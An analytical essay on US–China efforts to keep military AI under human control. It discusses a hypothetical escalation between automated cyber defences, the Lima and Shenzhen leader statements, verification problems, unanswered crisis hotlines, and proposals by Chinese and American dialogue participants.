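A crisis could begin without anyone ordering an attack. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report, outlines a danger that Jiang raised: one country's AI responds automatically to suspicious activity on a network, and the other country takes the response for an attack. During a naval standoff, it might go like this:

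1. Criminals take over a server in China and use it to probe an American satellite ground station.
2. The station's defensive AI traces the probe to the server and disables it within seconds. Nobody has to approve this, because the Americans regard it as defence.
3. The server was also relaying data from a Chinese early-warning radar. Chinese officers see part of their warning network go dark while American warships are nearby.
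4. China's defensive AI traces the disruption to the ground station and cuts its links. The station was carrying American missile warnings as well as ordinary military messages.
5. Each government now suspects that the other is blinding it before a missile strike, and has minutes to decide what to do.

At the fifth step, humans still control every nuclear weapon, but they have a false picture of what is happening. A rule that only people may order a nuclear launch would therefore not prevent this crisis, although it would leave someone able to stop it.

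A human check at the second step would help more, because an officer who had to approve the response might first find out what else the server was doing. But the check would cause a delay, which a real intruder could use to get further into the network, and avoiding that delay is the reason for automating the defence.

### From Lima to the Brookings proposals

Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to Saltini and Pan's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024). Two months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, China had refused to sign a non-binding declaration that included much the same principle, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The declaration dealt with military AI in general, so Beijing may have objected to something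 else in it.

The Lima statement partly answers the question Fu asked in 2019, because the two countries agreed on something without first having an AI crisis. But the promise was easy to make, since neither leader had much reason to want software deciding when to launch missiles. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that the statement covers only decisions to use nuclear weapons, not AI in the wider command network. The cyber crisis described above could therefore unfold without either government breaking its promise.

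In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su and Chernavskikh (2025) want states to go beyond the idea of a "human in the loop". They suggest that states define exactly how much human control is necessary and set red lines for how far, and in what ways, AI may be built into nuclear systems.

China's public language has since become less specific. Its 2025 arms control white paper returned to an older phrase, human control of "relevant weapon systems", according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026). A defence ministry spokesman used the same phrase in March 2026, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). The phrase could cover more weapons than the Lima statement, but it leaves "relevant" undefined.

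Trump and Xi barely touched on AI when they met in South Korea in October 2025, and no talks followed, according to CNAS (2026). In May 2026 they agreed to start an official dialogue. In September, before those talks had begun, two participants in the CISS–Brookings dialogue published suggestions in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* for what the governments might agree on.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command network or on strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed several measures, which AsiaOne summarizes:

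- red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems;
- protections for critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare;
- a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy;
- a military hotline for AI incidents.

These ideas go further than Lima because they deal with attacks on the command network as well as the launch decision. But a general could still personally order a cyberattack on the other side's early-warning radars without crossing the red lines on autonomous attacks, and it would be just as alarming as one started by a machine.

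It's also unclear whether the rules would apply to the automatic defence in the example, since the Americans wouldn't see disabling a server as starting an attack. The two governments would have to define "attack" as carefully as "human control". The hotline could at least let one government explain to the other what had happened. When the proposals came out, neither government had publicly endorsed them.

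### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month without reaching a formal AI agreement. Before the meeting, US officials had announced plans for a line of communication about AI incidents, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

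The three versions would have very different effects. If an officer ordered a large drone attack on an airfield and the drones then chose their own targets, the attack would satisfy the third version because a human launched it. It would break the first if choosing each target counts as a military decision. None of the three mentions nuclear weapons, although a nuclear strike would be a major military action.

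China's account is more cautious. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua attributes this to Xi and doesn't mention military decisions. It does say the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, so the lack of any mention of an agreement on military AI is noticeable, though Xinhua doesn't deny that there was one.

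Beijing has no obvious objection to the principle. Fu Cong, its UN ambassador, told the Security Council on 23 September that humans must always keep the final decision in military uses of AI, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). China's account of the meeting doesn't confirm that Beijing made this commitment to Washington. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI around the time of the summit. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

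No evidence connects Fu personally to the understandings in Lima or Shenzhen, and Washington had already adopted human control over nuclear decisions as its own policy in 2022. The dialogue she helped lead may have had some influence, and according to AsiaOne, its work helps inform official discussions. Jiang, who took part in it, was less encouraging, writing in May 2026 that a US–China track-two dialogue had called attention to the danger of cyberattacks becoming entangled with nuclear systems, but that its points had not become part of policy.

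## Doubts that such restraint can work

Even if both governments adopted every rule that Fu Ying and her colleagues have proposed, neither could easily tell whether the other was obeying. The United States could count Soviet missile silos by satellite during the Cold War, but satellite images cannot show whether a drone waits for a person's permission before it attacks.

### What a rival could check

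In her *Horizons* essay, Fu writes that many states have pledged not to deploy lethal autonomous weapons, but AI development is so secretive that nobody can be certain such weapons won't spread. She reports this as a worry of Kissinger and his co-authors, and offers no solution of her own.

Two loitering munitions can have the same airframe, camera and warhead, though one needs a person's permission to attack and the other doesn't. Inspectors could count them and measure their range without learning which was which. Reading the software would help only a little. Few armies would show a rival code that might reveal how to jam or fool the weapon, and any army could load a different program after the inspectors left. Inspectors also couldn't read much of what a modern AI system has learned, because it is stored as millions of numbers rather than as written rules.

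A rival could check some things around the software:

- **Procedures.** A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them, as Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*, explains. Chinese officials can read the directive and ask how the reviews work, but they can't sit in on one.
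- **Testing.** One army could let another watch a trial in which a drone loses its radio link and has to hold fire. This would show that the drone can hold fire, though not that its owner will keep that setting in a war. Qi, who teaches at Peking University, thinks the two countries might one day share some of their testing practices.
- **Incident reports.** If a drone strays over a border, its owner can hand over the time, the route and the suspected fault, and the other side can compare them with its own radar records. But the report comes after the event, and its authors can leave things out.

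Fu's proposed norm against attacking dams and nuclear power plants would be fairly easy to check. Satellites can detect a wrecked dam, and the attack breaks the norm whether a person or a program chose the target. Her "threshold for human involvement" is much harder to check, because the wreckage doesn't show whether anyone approved the strike.

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Fu's centre, concedes in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that verification problems and a lack of trust complicate any arms-control talks. Fu's history of the Cold War partly answers this concern, since she thinks verification mattered less than the major powers' agreement that they had to avoid nuclear war.

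Restraint without inspections works for rules a country would follow anyway. Neither government wants a program to launch its missiles by mistake, so neither needs an inspector to stop it. It works badly for rules that put an army at a disadvantage in battle, such as making drones wait for permission while the enemy is jamming their radio links. Each army would suspect the other of planning to change the setting on the first day of a war, and neither could prove that it had no such plan.

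### What the two militaries are doing

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is preparing for what it calls "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is used throughout intelligence work, planning and combat. According to Qi, Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for faster progress towards it and wants the PLA to be a world-class military by mid-century. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, describes significant Chinese investment and "apparent progress", but finds it difficult to establish where either military stands.

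None of this contradicts Fu, who expected armies to adopt AI and never asked them to stop. A refusal to talk would damage her case more, and Gregory Allen says the Chinese military did refuse. Allen, who wrote the 2019 report on China's AI strategy, later became director of strategy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. On 20 May 2022, after leaving the Pentagon, he wrote in CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* that during his time there the US military had twice asked for talks on reducing AI risks, and that "both times the Chinese military refused to allow the topic on the agenda."

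Allen names Fu among the Chinese figures whose public calls for such talks made the refusals surprising. He thinks China has little incentive to take part, since calling for dialogue already improves its reputation and the Americans publish a good deal about their own safety work. He also says that Chinese companies, including some the military owns, export weapons they advertise as capable of lethal autonomy, while China's papers to the UN in 2016 and 2018 supported a ban on using such weapons. Those papers didn't oppose developing them, so the exports show a gap in China's position more than a breach of it.

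His point about who can speak for the PLA is harder to answer. The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, not the government, so the Foreign Ministry has limited authority to speak for it. Fu spent her career in the ministry and the legislature. Her support for talks is therefore weak evidence that Chinese officers want them.

Allen had direct knowledge of the American requests, but he doesn't date them or report the PLA's reasons for refusing. Fu doesn't mention the refusals in her *Horizons* essay, where she blames Washington for showing "little willingness" to discuss AI governance. The two accounts may describe different periods. China did join the Geneva talks in 2024, and it raised AI as a possible area of cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026).

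Some reluctance remains in Fu's own circle. In the June 2026 collection, Sun advises the two countries to build on principles they already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". But Qi, in the same collection, wants regular channels for discussing military AI and thinks the subject should rank with nuclear weapons in bilateral talks.

Chinese sceptics can point to the US military's use of AI in its campaigns against Venezuela and Iran. CNAS, which reports this use, describes China's own ambitions for military AI as "clear but untested". In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, cited AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran as evidence that AI had moved from a supporting role to a key one, AsiaOne reported. CNAS writes of AI helping to plan and target strikes in the Middle East, and an officer could still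 have approved each "AI-directed" strike.

Still, the war may have made restraint harder. American commanders have now used AI in combat and may not want to limit it, and Chinese commanders have a reason to catch up before accepting limits. The political scientist Erica Lonergan reports in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins".

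CNAS accepts that China has a poor record of keeping bilateral promises, such as a 2015 deal on cybersecurity, but still favours talks. It argues that American diplomats can use talks to warn Beijing how the United States would respond to particular actions, and that discussing accidents doesn't require either side to give up a weapon. This defence of dialogue would appeal to hawks, but it leaves out the mutual limits Fu wants.

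### Agreeing on words

China and the United States can both endorse human control while doing quite different things. Suppose an AI system gives an officer 80 targets to approve in an hour. She has 45 seconds for each, and she approves them all. In another army, an officer spends a day studying one valley, confirms that no civilians are there, and then releases drones that pick their own targets. The second officer may have exercised more judgment, despite not approving any individual strike.

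Annett and Giordano would probably doubt that the first officer's approvals keep humans in control. In *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), they argue that asking someone to approve or veto a specific strike comes far too late for that. By then, the software may already have selected the images that matter, classified vehicles as hostile and left some options off the screen. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such tools can lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation "even where a human remains formally in control".

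Fu saw part of this in 2020, when she proposed a ban on some decision aids, but neither she nor her colleagues have settled what control requires. Tianjiao Jiang thinks researchers need to study how armies use AI before they can say what "meaningful human control" looks like in practice, according to the summary of Jiang's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*.

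The dialogue's two glossaries can stop a negotiator from assuming the other side means the same thing by a term, but they don't require anyone to change a definition. They also grow slowly, and the latest update to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) added only one term.

Qi defends starting with vague language. He proposes that the two countries jointly support the principle that armies should use AI weapons only under certain conditions, even without complete benchmarks for applying it. A vague principle at least gives diplomats something to make more precise later. But each government may cite it as proof that its existing weapons are acceptable, and then have less reason to negotiate.

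### Calls that nobody answered

A hotline seems to avoid most of these problems, since it requires no inspections and no agreed definition of control, but it does require someone to answer. In *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026), Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University and Alison McFarland of Princeton reviewed the history of crisis communication between the two countries. The table below draws on their review.

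| Year | Crisis | What happened to the contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The United States accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided | China's Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledged US radio messages, then ignored them |
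| 2020 | Beijing feared that Trump would start a crisis before the election | General Mark Milley used the defence hotline to reassure his Chinese counterpart |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan | Milley and the US defense secretary could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The US Navy shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refused the US defense secretary's call |

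The balloon case is especially awkward because American officials thought the two countries had set up the defence hotline for this sort of incident. China's Defence Ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for China's silence. Chinese leaders think hotlines encourage risky American operations near China, just as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed. Some Chinese strategists see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage. Junior officials can't speak to a foreign government until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days.

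In a cyber crisis such as one where each side's automated defences cut off the other's missile warnings, leaders would have only minutes to respond. The 2020 call offers some hope that China would answer, because it welcomed contact when it thought American military action might be imminent. A Chinese general who feared a first strike would have more reason to pick up than one who was angry about a balloon. But I would not want to rely on this, since it means the line works only once the crisis is severe enough to make leaders fear an attack.

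A better-designed channel might avoid some of the delay. Freeman and McFarland favour a text-based line, an idea they take from the risk researcher Christian Ruhl, because it would let a junior official acknowledge a message without committing to a reply. Qi would use the channel only to establish whether an AI anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, not to settle blame or solve the crisis. Each side would fill in a short template giving the time, the sector affected, its confidence about the cause, any signs of faking and the steps it has taken to contain the anomaly. The Chinese leadership could approve the template in advance, so officers wouldn't have to wait for instructions on what they may say.

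Regular meetings have a better record than emergency calls. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren take the two countries' military maritime talks as their model and argue that such dialogues last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. Freeman and McFarland partly credit the success in 2020 to participants in unofficial, track-two talks, who passed Chinese fears on to the Pentagon. That episode is probably the best evidence for Fu's way of working, although it concerned an election, not AI.

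### What kind of talks

In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and, according to the White House, to set up a channel for reporting incidents. By mid-November, public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

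Some American analysts want the dialogue to aim for much less than Fu proposes. In the Brookings article *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that it shouldn't seek a binding treaty "or even shared norms". They want technical experts to meet regularly and compare ways of testing AI models and reducing a few risks, such as cyberattacks, AI help with making biological or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They leave autonomous weapons off their initial list. The two sides wouldn't have to trade concessions.

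Their caution comes partly from the 2024 Geneva meeting. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. They also argue that each government had its own reasons for wanting to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and that the two negotiated only the announcement of this in the Lima statement. Others treat the statement as a bargain.

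Lonergan agrees that the new arrangements aren't arms control, because they restrain neither country's AI and include no verification or enforcement. She treats them as confidence-building measures, which can still lower the risk of accidental escalation. Qi goes further than either article, suggesting that the two countries discuss codes of conduct for military AI as well as crisis channels.

The Brookings format would suit some of Fu's proposals. Experts could compare methods for labelling training data or detecting tampering without negotiating over any weapon. But they couldn't use that format to agree on off-limits targets or a minimum human role, because those are shared norms. Lonergan's approach allows for discussion of military incidents, but a channel for explaining a drone's mistake doesn't limit what the drone may attack.

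In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) says former US officials support the talks partly because they could reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua, whom Freeman and McFarland cite, says China prefers secrecy while it builds up its ability to retaliate. The prospect of revealing such information could therefore put the PLA off even a modest exchange.

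### Her answer in Paris

Fu gave her fullest recent answer to pessimism about cooperation in Paris on 10 February 2025. She said people in China worry about the safety risks of using AI and of developing it further, and she added geopolitical interference as a third concern. In the English text that CISS published, she said American efforts to block China's technological progress had been "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation". She thought the safest future would combine America's lead in research with China's lead in applying AI, but admitted that many people saw no such prospect.

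She was speaking about AI in general and didn't discuss weapons. She explains why trust is scarce but offers no way to inspect software, define human control or ensure that someone answers a hotline. Her argument also resembles the attitude that Freeman and McFarland blame for the unanswered calls. They say Beijing regards crisis channels as a distraction from the "root cause" of instability, Washington's political hostility. A hotline that works only when relations are good will fail in a crisis.

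The timing doesn't support her very well either. The refusals Allen describes came before October 2022, when Washington introduced its broad controls on advanced AI chips, though it had already restricted Huawei and other Chinese companies. In November 2026 the United States tightened its chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen summit, and the leaders still agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Technology restrictions evidently don't prevent every agreement, although they may help explain why this one contains so little.

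She has a stronger case where the restrictions affect safety. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws, and set up a programme to help organizations protect their systems. By July the programme included 150 organizations in 15 countries but no Chinese institutions, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, and the company had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. The refusal has obvious security reasons, since a model that finds flaws can help an attacker as well as a defender. But it also leaves Chinese networks less protected, and a criminal who takes over a poorly defended Chinese server can use it to start the kind of crisis both governments fear.

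Fu doesn't seem to have said anything new in public about military AI in 2026. Her reflections on that February's Munich Security Conference, as summarized in China Policy's *Fu Ying on the 2026 Munich Security Conference*, cover Europe, Japan and American pressure on China. She saw an opening for China to advance technological cooperation and steady relations among the major powers, but the summary includes no proposal for limiting AI weapons.
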